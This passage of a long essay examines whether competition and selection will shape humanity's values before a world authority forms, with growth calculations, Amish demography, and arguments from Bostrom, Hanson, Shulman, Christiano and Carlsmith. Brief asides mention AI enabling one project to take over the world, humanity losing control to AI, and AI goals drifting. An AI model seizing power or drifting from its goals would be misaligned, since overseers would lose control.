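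The other participant replies that a well-built government could manage without competition, and that hunter-gatherer bands stayed functional largely because nature punished mistakes. A reader adds that even the American government owes little of its stability to foreign competition and most of it to domestic politics. The reply again appeals to the lack of an enemy, arguing that without foreign rivals the American states would probably split up in the end.

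Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would replace competition with testing, in which many copies of an AGI could look for faults in one another, much as rival states exploit each other's weaknesses. But a rival also attacks weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Hanson's account of software also applies to an AI-run government as much as to any other, since every repair adds something that complicates later repairs. Resetting the system would remove these complications but also erase much of what it had learned.

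An authority could avoid many of these problems by preventing change, because its original system would then never become outdated. Permanence therefore seems most plausible for a government willing to stop progress. Hanson's worry about rot applies more to one that wants growth, new science and a satisfied population, because it would have to keep rebuilding itself without losing control. Stopping progress has its own dangers, though. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it might prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

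### Distance

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Britain governed Australia in the early nineteenth century by letters that took much longer to arrive, so slow communication alone is unlikely to prevent one authority from ruling the solar system.

The stars are much further away. The nearest is 4.2 light-years from the sun, so an official there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. If a settlement there declared independence, the news would take about four years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to arrive. Rebels in a settlement 100 light-years away would have 1,100 years to prepare before the fleet arrived.

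It could therefore matter a great deal whether people unite before they settle other planets. One participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that if they settle first, the speed of light will divide humanity forever, so nobody should settle Mars until there is a world government. But only a world government could enforce this ban, because every country would gain by reaching new land first. The same participant admits that the proposal sounds absurd when applied to Europe after Columbus. The worry is also more convincing for other stars than for Mars, which is close enough to govern and might depend on supplies from Earth for a long time.

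One country might control access to space without a treaty. In a discussion for Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States could lock its rivals out. They suggest it might have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service. But rivals could fight back, for example by jamming, and would be trying to build their own rockets. A launch lead of a few years would also have little effect on who settles other stars centuries later.

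If unification came first, the authority could send a copy of the same AI administrator with every expedition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could preserve a single set of values even among settlements too far apart to communicate. The founders could also agree in advance how settlements would resolve their differences if they met. A more cautious authority might stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take only a few years.

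Such a civilisation might count as one of Bostrom's singletons without a ruler. It is less clear whether it would meet Weber's test, because no central authority could use force in most of its territory until long after a crisis was over. Its unity would depend on every administrator remaining loyal. If each settlement had a one in a million chance per year of breaking away, the authority would lose one about every 1,000 years if it had 1,000 settlements, and about one a year if it had a million.

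Neighbouring settlements might be able to retake the lost ones, since they would be closer than Earth and run by loyal copies. But if settlements had a strong defensive advantage, the losses would be permanent. The same advantage would protect settlements that had been independent from the start. This is a reason to think the yearly chance of unification may fall over time, perhaps fast enough that a single authority never forms.

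The expansion of the universe may eventually make a single authority impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years the universe will have expanded so much that travellers from any galaxy could reach only a few dozen others. Each group of galaxies could still have its own authority, but none could give orders to the rest.

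## How much selection happens before a world authority forms

Someone may be sure that a world authority will form one day without knowing who will be around to form it. The wait could last centuries or millennia, and groups will go on competing in the meantime. The timing argument has five steps:

1. Until a world authority forms, independent groups compete, and nobody can stop all of them from using whatever helps them spread.
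2. Some groups gain children, converts, copies or territory faster than others.
3. If members pass on the traits behind this success, the faster groups make up more and more of the world.
4. The founders of the authority come from whoever is left, and powerful, at the time.
5. They build it to serve their own values, which may differ a great deal from the values people hold today.

So eventual unification would not by itself preserve today's values. They could still survive, since the faster groups might share them or might lose their advantage before it matters. Values can also change without selection, as when people change their minds after hearing a good argument.

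### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical case for the first three steps is the replacement of hunting and gathering by farming, which a fairly small difference in growth could have produced. If the number of farmers grew 0.3 per cent a year faster than the number of hunter-gatherers, farmers would have gone from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 3,000 years. Hardly anyone would have noticed the difference at the time, because it comes to only about 8 per cent in each 25-year generation.

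Assadi cites work by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009) for the claim that early farmers were less healthy. This kind of evidence comes mostly from skeletons, because poor diet and infection can leave marks on bones and teeth. But a person usually has to live with an illness for some time before it marks the bones, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. The comparison is therefore less certain than a count of diseased bones suggests.

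In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi acknowledges that nobody left memoirs explaining that they had not wanted to become farmers, and that farming may have been the better life. In that case, a process that nobody chose would have led to something people would have chosen. His main point would still hold, because farming could have spread whether or not it made anyone better off, since a population can be sicker than its neighbours and still raise more children.

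Which lineages were lost depends on whether farmers replaced hunter-gatherers or hunter-gatherers took up farming themselves. For Europe, Assadi cites a genetic study by Robert Sokal and colleagues (1991) supporting the view that farmers moved in and outnumbered the hunter-gatherers, so many family lines dwindled along with the way of life. Later studies of ancient DNA also found that Europe's first farmers descended mostly from people in Anatolia, though they mixed with local hunter-gatherers over time.

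Most people were probably farmers by 3,000 years ago. If a world government had somehow formed then, its founders would have been kings, priests and landowners who lived on grain that other people grew. They could have stopped further competition between ways of life, but they would have had little reason to bring back foraging, which had already lost to farming.

### Growth against waiting time

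Whether selection finishes before unification depends on two speeds. If one lineage grows faster than the rest of the population by s a year, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's changes as follows:

Ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(st)

As with countries' shares of world output, the time required depends on how many times the ratio must grow. Going from 1 to 50 per cent takes it from 1/99 to 1, so:

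t = ln(99) / s = 4.6 / s

At s = 0.03, or 3 per cent a year, this takes about 153 years. At s = 1, it takes 4.6 years.

Now suppose that unification has the same chance of happening every year, and that the average wait is W years. The chance that the faster lineage reaches half the population first is e^(−t/W). For an average wait of 300 years, this is 0.60 when s is 0.03 and 0.98 when s is 1. The table adds two slower rates, along with a wait in the range Wendt guessed and one closer to Taagepera's dates:

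| Extra growth a year (s) | Years from 1 to 50 per cent | Average wait of 150 years | Average wait of 300 years | Average wait of 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1,149 | Under 1% | 2% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 460 | 5% | 22% | 79% |
| 0.03 | 153 | 36% | 60% | 93% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 97% | 98% | Over 99% |

The first row is for a trait whose carriers have about 10 per cent more children in each generation. That is strong selection by the standards of human genetics, but probably still too slow to matter if unification took only a few centuries. Customs and institutions can spread faster than genes because people can adopt them without being born into them.

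A lineage's starting share has only a modest effect on how long it takes to reach half the population. A lineage that begins with one person in a million needs only three times as long as one that begins with one in a hundred. But the date of unification matters a lot once a lineage is no longer rare. Wendt's guess is 100 to 200 years. At 3 per cent a year, the lineage in the example has 17 per cent of the population after 100 years and 80 per cent after 200.

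Half the population is also an arbitrary threshold. A lineage could include most of the people but have little military power, or the reverse, and the founders of a world authority are more likely to come from the groups with military power.

### A group that doubles every twenty years

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, are growing at about the rate in the example. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026, compared with 318,390 in 2017. The average increase was about 3.1 per cent a year. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, though at 3.1 per cent it would take 22. Growth over the latest year was only about 2.5 per cent, but a single year's estimate may not mean much.

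Almost all the growth comes from large families, since few outsiders join. The college reports that parents have five or more children on average and that at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. Its page *Population Growth* adds that a few people leave after baptism and that the rate varies between communities. Steve Nolt, director of the college's centre for Amish studies, gave the radio station WYSU (2024) higher figures of six to seven children, nearly 90 per cent of whom join.

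A simple calculation shows how much these departures matter. If deaths before adulthood are rare, a group grows in each generation by a factor of:

Growth = children per couple × share who stay / 2

If Amish couples have five children and 85 per cent of those children stay, the group grows by a factor of 2.1 each generation. Over a 25-year generation, that is 3 per cent a year, very close to the actual rate since 2017. Nolt's figures would give more than 4 per cent, which looks too high. If nobody left, the group would grow by 3.7 per cent a year, so defection lowers annual growth by less than one percentage point. About 60 per cent of the children would have to leave before the group stopped growing.

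If the Amish kept growing at 3.1 per cent a year and the rest of the American population stayed at about 340 million, they would make up half the country in about 215 years. At the latest year's lower rate, it would take about 270. If the rest of the world's population stayed at 8 billion, they would make up half the world in about 320 years at the higher rate or 400 at the lower. If the average wait for unification is 300 years, the chance that they would reach half the world's population before unification is 35 per cent at the higher rate and 26 per cent at the lower.

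These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The Amish depend on other Americans to buy their goods, defend the country and train the doctors they visit. They already start new settlements partly to get affordable farmland, according to the college, and land would be much scarcer if there were a hundred times as many of them. They are also pacifists, so even a very large Amish population might have little influence over who controlled the world's armies.

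The Hutterites, a related group who hold their property in common, show the risk of extrapolating birth rates. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom mentions that they had been growing despite high defection because the average woman had nine children. That figure comes from research on mid-twentieth-century families. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so projecting the old rate forward would have badly overestimated the group's future size.

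### Two futures without much to value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what might happen if minds that technology could alter competed for a long time. He gives two scenarios, both involving uploads, which are hypothetical computer copies of human brains.

He calls the first one "The Mindless Outsourcers". Uploads find they can save effort by buying skills from specialists. One stops doing its own arithmetic, then hires a language module to express its thoughts, and finally lets an executive module run its life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they lose ground to more efficient competitors. In the end there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with one another. Such a society could be richer and more complex than ours without anyone in it being conscious.

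In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds stay conscious but give up nearly everything they once enjoyed. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but in a different economy the most successful worker might do nothing but repetitive work to improve some minor measure of output.

Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has so far, without predicting either outcome. Whole, human-like minds may turn out to be the most efficient kind, but he sees no compelling reason to be sure of it. They may be efficient only for brains made of neurons, which can't swap parts or send large amounts of data to one another.

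One objection from biology is that competition might preserve music and jokes as displays of quality. Peacocks' tails and expensive parties are hard to fake, so they prove health or wealth even though they look useless. Bostrom replies that advanced minds might have easier ways to prove their qualities. Banks already prefer to see an applicant's accounts rather than an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Some such displays also have little value in themselves, as when chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

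Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things other than work. They could lose everything they own to competitors, or they could keep their numbers while their share of the world's resources shrank towards nothing. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

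### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent them

If selection favours one of these futures, people could resist it by stopping the more competitive types from arising or by changing the conditions that make those types successful. Bostrom thinks the first approach would fail, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Removing all such people would be neither practical nor ethical, and preventing new ones from appearing might require a society in which nobody could experiment or change.

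The remaining option is to change what succeeds, for example by having a government tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic minds. Bostrom doubts that these minds would be safe in a free market without such help. Stronger competitors might steal from them or capture the government, their descendants might not share their interests, and each person who wanted them to survive might leave others to support them.

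But a country that adopted this policy alone would be less productive than its rivals, so selection would act between countries instead. If the policy slowed a country's growth by 0.5 percentage points a year, its economy would halve relative to its rivals' in about 140 years. If it slowed growth by 50 percentage points a year in an economy of fast-copying minds, the same decline would take less than 17 months. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to outcompete it. His 2005 note on singletons lists this ability among their advantages.

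A strong defensive advantage would be an exception to this conclusion. A country with one could keep its territory, although its share of newly claimed resources might fall. The country could therefore protect eudaemonic people from extinction, but might not prevent the loss of opportunity that also worries Bostrom.

Bostrom gives no date by which a singleton must exist. He says only that the long run "may actually be quite short", especially if minds can be uploaded. The deadline therefore depends mainly on when people invent minds that are easy to copy.

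A singleton that formed late might still help the losing side. Bostrom imagines a war over resources in which several coalitions bargain for allies. If agents could bind themselves permanently to a coalition, some eudaemonic agents might join the eventual winner and secure lasting protection before they became too weak to be worth recruiting. He regards this as a wasteful and risky route to a singleton that people could have created directly.

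### Minds that can be copied

Humans reproduce slowly, which keeps most selection slow. As Bostrom notes, a couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes 15 years to mature. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost at once, and he suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become more than 8 billion in 33 days.

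In practice, the supply of computers would stop such growth long before then, but selection would continue. Owners could replace the minds already running on their computers with a version that did better work, so the population could change completely without growing. A relative growth rate of 1 a year, as in the last row of the table, means that the better version doubles its ratio to the others about every eight months, which is not very fast for software.

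Selection requires variation, and exact copies would not vary. But Bostrom thinks uploads might still change as they learned, gained new abilities or combined modules from different sources, even if they checked every copy for errors. The first uploads would also come from different people. If one in a thousand was willing to make unlimited copies of itself, its copies could soon outnumber the other uploads.

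Bostrom expects that unlimited copying would also drive down incomes, perhaps until most uploads earned barely enough to pay for their computers. People are much richer than their ancestors because economies have grown faster than populations, but uploads could copy themselves faster than any economy could grow. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

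This is speculative because nobody has uploaded a human brain or knows whether it is possible. Even if AI systems filled the same role, the earlier estimate of 98 per cent would be too high if AI also sped up unification. That estimate assumes that copied minds make selection much faster but that the average wait for a world authority stays at 300 years. Forethought suggests that AI might give one project the power to take over the world. If the average wait fell to five years, a lineage with s = 1 would have only a 40 per cent chance of reaching half the population before a world authority formed.

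### Trends that end early

A lineage may lose its advantage before it has had time to take over. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if wars change quickly. When technology keeps changing what works, no practice stays advantageous long enough to replace all the others. He thinks this is one reason choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does.

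Suppose a lineage has an advantage of 3 per cent a year, but new technology changes the conditions every 50 years. In the first 50 years, the lineage would grow from 1 per cent of the population to just over 4 per cent. If the next technology favoured its rivals by the same amount, it would fall back to 1 per cent. If each period were equally likely to favour either side, the net effect of the gains and losses would typically take about nine periods, or 470 years, to become as large as the effect of an uninterrupted trend over 153 years.

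This protects against slow selection much better than against fast selection. At s = 1, a lineage can go from 1 to 50 per cent in under five years, so conditions would have to change direction every few years to stop it. Some traits, such as a desire for more children or more copies of oneself, may also be useful under almost any technology.

Assadi also thinks technological change will eventually slow, since there is probably a best way to do most things within fixed laws of nature. Selection would then have time to finish. A world authority that formed while technology was still changing quickly would inherit a more varied population than one that formed after long stagnation.

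### The dream time

Wealth may also weaken competition. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) argues that the present era is a "dreamtime" in which people in rich countries can live long and happy lives while holding false beliefs and making choices that do nothing to help them reproduce. In the podcast interview, Assadi contrasts a fisherman near subsistence, who would soon suffer if he were wrong about where the fish are, with himself, whose opinions about Russian politics have almost no effect on his fitness.

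Countries have similar freedom. Assadi believes fossil fuels are more dangerous than nuclear power and leave countries economically worse off. Many countries still restrict nuclear power more heavily, but no competitor has conquered them for it.

Hanson expects the dreamtime to end. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, yet our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow eventually. Groups with many children would then grow faster than the economy and bring incomes back near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevented it. The *Introduction* to his book *The Age of Em* makes the same exception for a government that spans the universe.

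This is a reason to expect more competition eventually, but not necessarily before a world authority forms. Even growth by a factor of 10^70 would take about 23,000 years at one doubling a century. Population growth could end the dreamtime much sooner. In 2009 Bostrom put the world economy's average growth at about 3 per cent a year, and the Amish population has recently grown at almost the same rate. If most people in the world had families as large as Amish ones, income per person would soon stop rising. One reader of Hanson's post replied that rulers would restrict reproduction once it caused them problems. That seems plausible for some countries, though others might gain by not restricting it.

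Wealth also does much less to prevent selection through birth rates than selection through death. Someone who makes poor choices in a rich country will probably survive, but someone who has no children will still leave no descendants. The Amish population has kept growing in the United States, where prosperity lets nearly all Amish children survive and also lets other Americans choose to have one child or none.

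Values can change even when selection is weak. In a later post, *dreamtime drift*, Hanson writes that in his original essay he noticed the fall in selection pressures but missed how quickly cultures were changing from within. He adds that he had given little thought to how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be. If he is right about cultural change, a world authority that formed before selection strengthened again could still inherit values quite unlike ours.

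### Children who differ from their parents

The growth calculation assumes that everyone in a lineage passes on its traits. Amish families come close to this, but many traits spread or disappear in other ways. Bostrom cites a study in which women with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Yet graduates have become far more common over the past century, because universities recruit the children of people who never attended one. Graduates would have become rare if education passed only from parents to children.

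Conversion out of a religious group can cancel much of its advantage in birth rates. If births alone would make the group grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, but 2 per cent of its members left each year, its advantage would be only about 1 point. It would then need roughly 460 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the population, rather than 153. Those who left might keep some of their parents' habits, such as a preference for large families, so that preference could continue to spread even if the religion that had encouraged it did not.

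On the podcast, Assadi recommends a research note that disputes the view that high-fertility groups must eventually make the world's population grow again. The formula used for the Amish shows how the note could be right. A group that had three children per couple and kept 60 per cent of them would shrink by a tenth each generation.

Selection can occur even while the total population is shrinking. If one group shrank by 0.5 per cent a year while everyone else shrank by 1.5 per cent, the first group would grow relative to the rest by about 1 per cent a year. A falling world population could therefore change in composition as quickly as a growing one.

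Selection may also favour groups that keep their members. A community that loses half its children has a reason to teach them differently or limit their contact with outsiders. If such methods work, the communities that use them will become more common, and a larger share of children will stay in the community they were born into. Today's defection rates may therefore overstate how much protection defection will give in the long run.

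### Could an authority reverse the changes?

An authority that formed late might still undo some of the effects of competition, most easily in digital minds. Assadi suggests that people could reset AI systems whose goals had drifted. Bostrom describes "safety pacts" in which a mind gives someone it trusts the power to reverse changes that its earlier self would have rejected. An upload could give that power to an unmodified copy of itself. Copying could make selection much faster, but it could also leave a better record of what selection had removed.

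Other changes would be much harder to undo, because people come to depend on them. Bostrom puts the world's population in hunter-gatherer times at about 4 million, so a government that restored that way of life today might be able to feed only one person in 2,000. Similarly, a future economy might not be able to support its population if everyone went back to working the way people do now.

An authority could still protect a small remnant. India bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island in the Andamans, where a few dozen to a few hundred people live by hunting, fishing and gathering. The ban may save their way of life from extinction, but it gives that way of life no influence over the rest of the world. Bostrom would still count its supporters as outcompeted in his second sense.

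The authority would also have to want to reverse the changes. Assadi expects that future agents will probably think their way of life is reasonable, partly because societies work better when their members like how they live. People who love constant work, for example, might pity us for taking weekends off. A backup can preserve old values only if someone with different values decides to restore it, or if its owners have bound their successors to do so.

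### A lower bound with a deadline

Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is the chance that all three of his safeguards are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for example, that these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying them gives about 17 per cent. This is a lower bound because a world government or one of the other safeguards might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi adds that anyone who thinks humanity might first go extinct, or lose control to AI, should reduce the figure. If the chance of that is one in six, the bound falls to 14 per cent.

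Assadi's formula does not state when a world government has to form. Its first term should be the probability that no world government forms in time, which equals the chance that none ever forms plus the chance that one forms too late. Assadi does not make this correction, although he recognises that competition may change people's values before anyone can stop it.

Suppose that the second and third terms are still 0.6 and 0.7. If a world government ever forms, let the average wait be 300 years, with the same yearly chance as before. The table compares the original bound with the corrected one, using the two deadlines from the growth calculation:

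| Chance that a world government ever forms | Original bound | Deadline of 153 years | Deadline of 4.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 60% | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| 20% | 34% | 39% | 42% |

The correction matters most to someone who is certain that world government is coming. For that person, the original formula gives a bound of zero, while the corrected formula gives 25 per cent with a deadline of 153 years. The correction hardly affects someone who already doubts that a world government will ever form.

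Nobody knows the real deadline, and there may not be a single one, because values can change gradually. The date when a lineage reaches half the population is only a stand-in for the date when the future counts as evolutionary in Assadi's sense. In the Amish example, few people would say the future became evolutionary exactly when the Amish reached half the population.

The other two safeguards also have to be in place before the most competitive groups take over. A treaty signed afterward would protect the world those groups wanted, and a strong defensive advantage might make their gains harder to reverse.

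## Which values and lineages persist

How much survives of the groups that have fallen behind depends partly on whether the world authority forms by conquest or by agreement.

A conqueror can impose its laws, schools and officials on the losers, but it rarely passes on all of its values and ancestry. Spain's conquest of Mexico spread the Spanish language and Catholicism, but most Mexicans today also have indigenous ancestors, so many family lines outlived the Aztec state and its religion. Values can also pass from the losers to the winners. The Mongols conquered Persia, but by about 1300 their rulers in Persia had converted to Islam, the religion of the people they governed. Those rulers needed Persian officials to run the country. A conqueror whose machines did all the work would have less reason to adopt anything from the people it defeated.

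### A bargain struck too late

In a negotiated union, no group has to give up everything, but the terms will reflect what each could get by refusing. Fearon's reasoning about war applies here too. Suppose control of everything the authority will govern is worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting over it, whoever won. If a group has 40 per cent of the world's power and the same chance of winning, it can expect 30 from a war and its rivals 50, so both sides should prefer any settlement that gives the group between 30 and 50.

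Now suppose the group's share of power falls to 10 per cent before anyone negotiates:

| Group's share of power | What it can expect from war | Settlements both sides prefer to war | Settlement if they split the savings evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 30 | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 0 to 20 | 10 |

With 10 per cent of the power, the group could not get even the worst deal it would have accepted with 40 per cent. To fall that far, the ratio of its power to everyone else's has to shrink sixfold. This takes 60 years if its rivals' power grows 3 percentage points a year faster than its own, and less than two years at the speeds that copied minds might reach.

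Voting rules can make the loss more abrupt. If each article of a constitution needs a two-thirds majority, a group with 40 per cent of the votes can block any article it dislikes. If its share falls to 10 per cent, it can no longer block anything alone and must hope that larger groups need its support.

A group that expects to decline has good reason to seek a union early, but its rivals have just as much reason to wait. The declining group's main leverage is the threat to fight while it still can. It could also ask for a guaranteed share regardless of its size, as the American constitution gives every state two senators whatever its population. Such a guarantee would need protection from the groups that later outgrew the declining one.

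Assadi counts a compromise as a chosen future if it falls within the range that the dominant actors would have accepted before the competition began. A settlement of 10 is outside the original range of 30 to 50. But the group's rivals would presumably have happily accepted 90, so this settlement alone would not make the future evolutionary in Assadi's sense. It would be evolutionary only if the competition also changed the winners until they wanted something almost nobody had wanted at the start.

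### Does competition remove altruism?

Groups that spend resources on helping strangers or enjoying life have less left for growth. This suggests that competition will gradually remove such values, as in Bostrom's scenarios. Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013), who work on the long-term effects of AI, argued that competition need not remove them.

Shulman imagined two civilisations that start near each other and settle the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up by behaving almost exactly like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then starting to create happy lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions for this switch, but would already need huge stores of data for navigation and building. Shulman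 guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that luck would produce.

A tiny handicap would still be decisive if the race went on forever. Shulman replies that it cannot, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. The Eudaimonians also would not have to match every wasteful tactic, since burning resources for a little more speed would gain the Locusts less and less as empty space ran out.

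Christiano made the argument more general. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want to do with them later. Selection therefore favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two funds start equal and each earn 5 per cent a year, but one owner spends 1 per cent of his fund each year and the other spends 3 per cent. After a century the patient owner has 88 per cent of their combined wealth, whether he is saving for famine relief or for his own luxuries.

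Christiano thought history looks different because evolved creatures rarely work backwards from distant goals. Animals that happen to like food and mating leave more descendants without planning to. People also pass on their values badly, as when children disagree with their parents or a charity slowly comes to resemble the people it can hire. He expected machines to remove much of this difficulty, because their makers might be able to set a successor's values directly.

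The argument needs several conditions to hold together:

- Agents plan far ahead, and can put off what they want for as long as the competition lasts.
- Their successors keep the original aims. If one successor in a hundred abandons them, only 37 per cent of lines still have them after 100 handovers.
- Carrying the aims costs almost nothing in the meantime.
- The competition eventually ends, and those who stop competing can keep what they hold.

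Secure property is probably the most doubtful of these. Shulman's argument works if civilisations can keep the stars they settle. If they can't, the first one to shift its resources from weapons to happiness becomes the easiest to rob, so everyone has to keep arming. Digital minds may be able to pass on their values more faithfully than people can, because they can be copied, although copies can share the same mistakes.

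People also cannot postpone acting on some values. A utilitarian can save up resources and create happiness later, but a person who values keeping the Sabbath, or a simple life in a small community, wants to live that way now. An Amish community that spent a million years behaving like Locusts would not have preserved the Amish way of life, even if its last members intended to return to it. The argument therefore applies mainly to values about outcomes, and much less to customs.

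### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts part of this. He thinks far-sighted altruists who compete as hard as everyone else may keep some influence, so selection might not eliminate altruism. But he expects much of today's altruism to disappear because it rests on emotions with no strategic use. He thinks powerful agents will keep cooperating with one another because it benefits them, while concern for the powerless, such as animals, brings them no such benefit.

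Tomasik also doubts that extreme patience is much of an advantage. Corporations and rich people already have great influence over governments, and it is hard to see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists also invest in AI companies, so altruists could not count on gaining influence over AI while others ignored it. And an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient as any altruist. Without better evidence, his starting guess is that the mix of egoists and altruists in the long run will resemble the mix among powerful people today.

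These objections weaken the claim that altruists will win, but they mostly leave intact the more modest claim that selection need not remove them. If patient egoists and patient altruists grow at the same rate, their shares stay the same. Christiano mostly contrasts altruists with egoists. A later paper, *Should we expect the future to be good*, recasts this as a contrast between people who care about the long term and people who do not, since his argument is much less plausible otherwise. The paper challenges all three premises it finds in his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

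Tomasik's other reason for doubt is that values change a great deal over time even without competition. He thinks evolutionary pressure on human values is weak at present, apart from cases like the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children. Even if selection favored neither altruists nor egoists, people in 2500 might care about things that we would find strange or horrifying.

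### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Shulman and Christiano's argument assumes that agents with good values can copy whatever methods work for their rivals, which Christiano later called strategy-stealing. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said this assumption may well fail in important ways.

He separates the problem of wasteful races from the problem of Locusts, which people often confuse. In a wasteful race, all the competitors would prefer to slow down and keep more of their resources, so a binding agreement would help them all. For example, two civilisations that want different things could agree to stop burning stars for speed. Locusts, in his sense, want expansion itself. They lose nothing they care about by burning a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so no deal would persuade them to stop.

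Carlsmith lists other ways good values might be a handicap. Decent agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may have fragile humans to protect, or spend time and money checking that their values have not changed. Some aims may be easier to spread by persuasion. The most effective strategy may also involve so much suffering that using it would defeat the purpose of winning.

He concedes that his choice of rival makes the argument easier, because he can pick whichever of all possible values does best against ours. Whether anyone would create such a rival is a separate question. He also warns against assuming that a universe of Locusts would have no value. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and nobody knows whether minds that intelligent would be conscious.

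Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require restraining this kind of competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create minds that value only growth. This remedy frightens him too, because a power strong enough to enforce the ban could also enforce stagnation or tyranny.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how colonists at the edge of an expanding civilisation would behave if selection had enough time to act. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how far and fast to send their seeds, and how tough to make them. Tougher seeds are better at surviving collisions with dust and cosmic rays, but they take more resources to make.

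The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the colony's resources when it launches, minus the fixed amount needed to build a launcher. C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. If a colony has enough resources for 1,000 seeds and 100 must leave for each one that arrives, then G is 10.

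A frontier colony with a G of 10 could spread faster. Another colony could launch its seeds sooner, or aim them further away, and still have more than one surviving descendant. Its line would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This process stops only when G falls to 1, when losses between stars offset the large growth at each star and an average of one seed from each frontier colony survives to found a new colony.

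Toughness is extremely valuable because nearly every seed dies. If each light-year carries the same risk of destruction, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Hanson's equations also imply a formula for the speed of the frontier:

1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here w is the frontier's speed, v is a seed's speed in flight, m is the rate of loss per light-year, and g is the colony's growth rate when it launches. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, the rate of loss is 1 per cent per light-year, and colonies grow by 5 per cent a year, the frontier moves at about 45.5 per cent of the speed of light. If some colonists spend part of their income on art and leisure, and so grow by only 4 per cent a year, their frontier moves at about 44.4 per cent. After 100,000 years, they are about 1,000 light-years behind, and others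 have already taken the best stars.

Frontier colonists would still be patient about some things. Hanson finds that they would not launch until growth at home had begun to slow, and that they would have infinite patience for investments whose returns kept pace with the frontier, which is close to Christiano's conclusion. But they would put less value on anything that fell behind, including the places they had left.

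Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Most of the settled universe would end up far behind the frontier, where descendants who kept their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up rather than stay and build lasting civilisations. He offers this partly to explain why we see so many unused stars, since a wave of colonists might have passed long ago and taken only what supported fast growth. A slower group with other values could follow and use what was left. If it started from the same place and moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half the volume the first wave did.

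These results depend on several assumptions. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony is free to act on its own. Technology has stopped changing, and the wave has travelled far enough for selection to be complete. Hanson neglects differences in the resources needed to defend a settled oasis, and says future work should examine property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies.

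*Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing a billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 100 million successive colonies. A civilisation that launched probes directly at distant galaxies would need very few, so its founders' values would face far less selection.

Strong coordination before departure could have a similar effect. Hanson (2008) writes that the "personalities" of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In a 1998 email exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that if colonists formed large regions, the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

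Hanson and Shulman disagree less than it may seem. The artists in the example fall behind because they spend income at every stop, whereas Shulman's Eudaimonians spend nothing until they can no longer affect the frontier. Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Those traits might be easier to program into a probe than to find in people.

### Territory that outsiders cannot take

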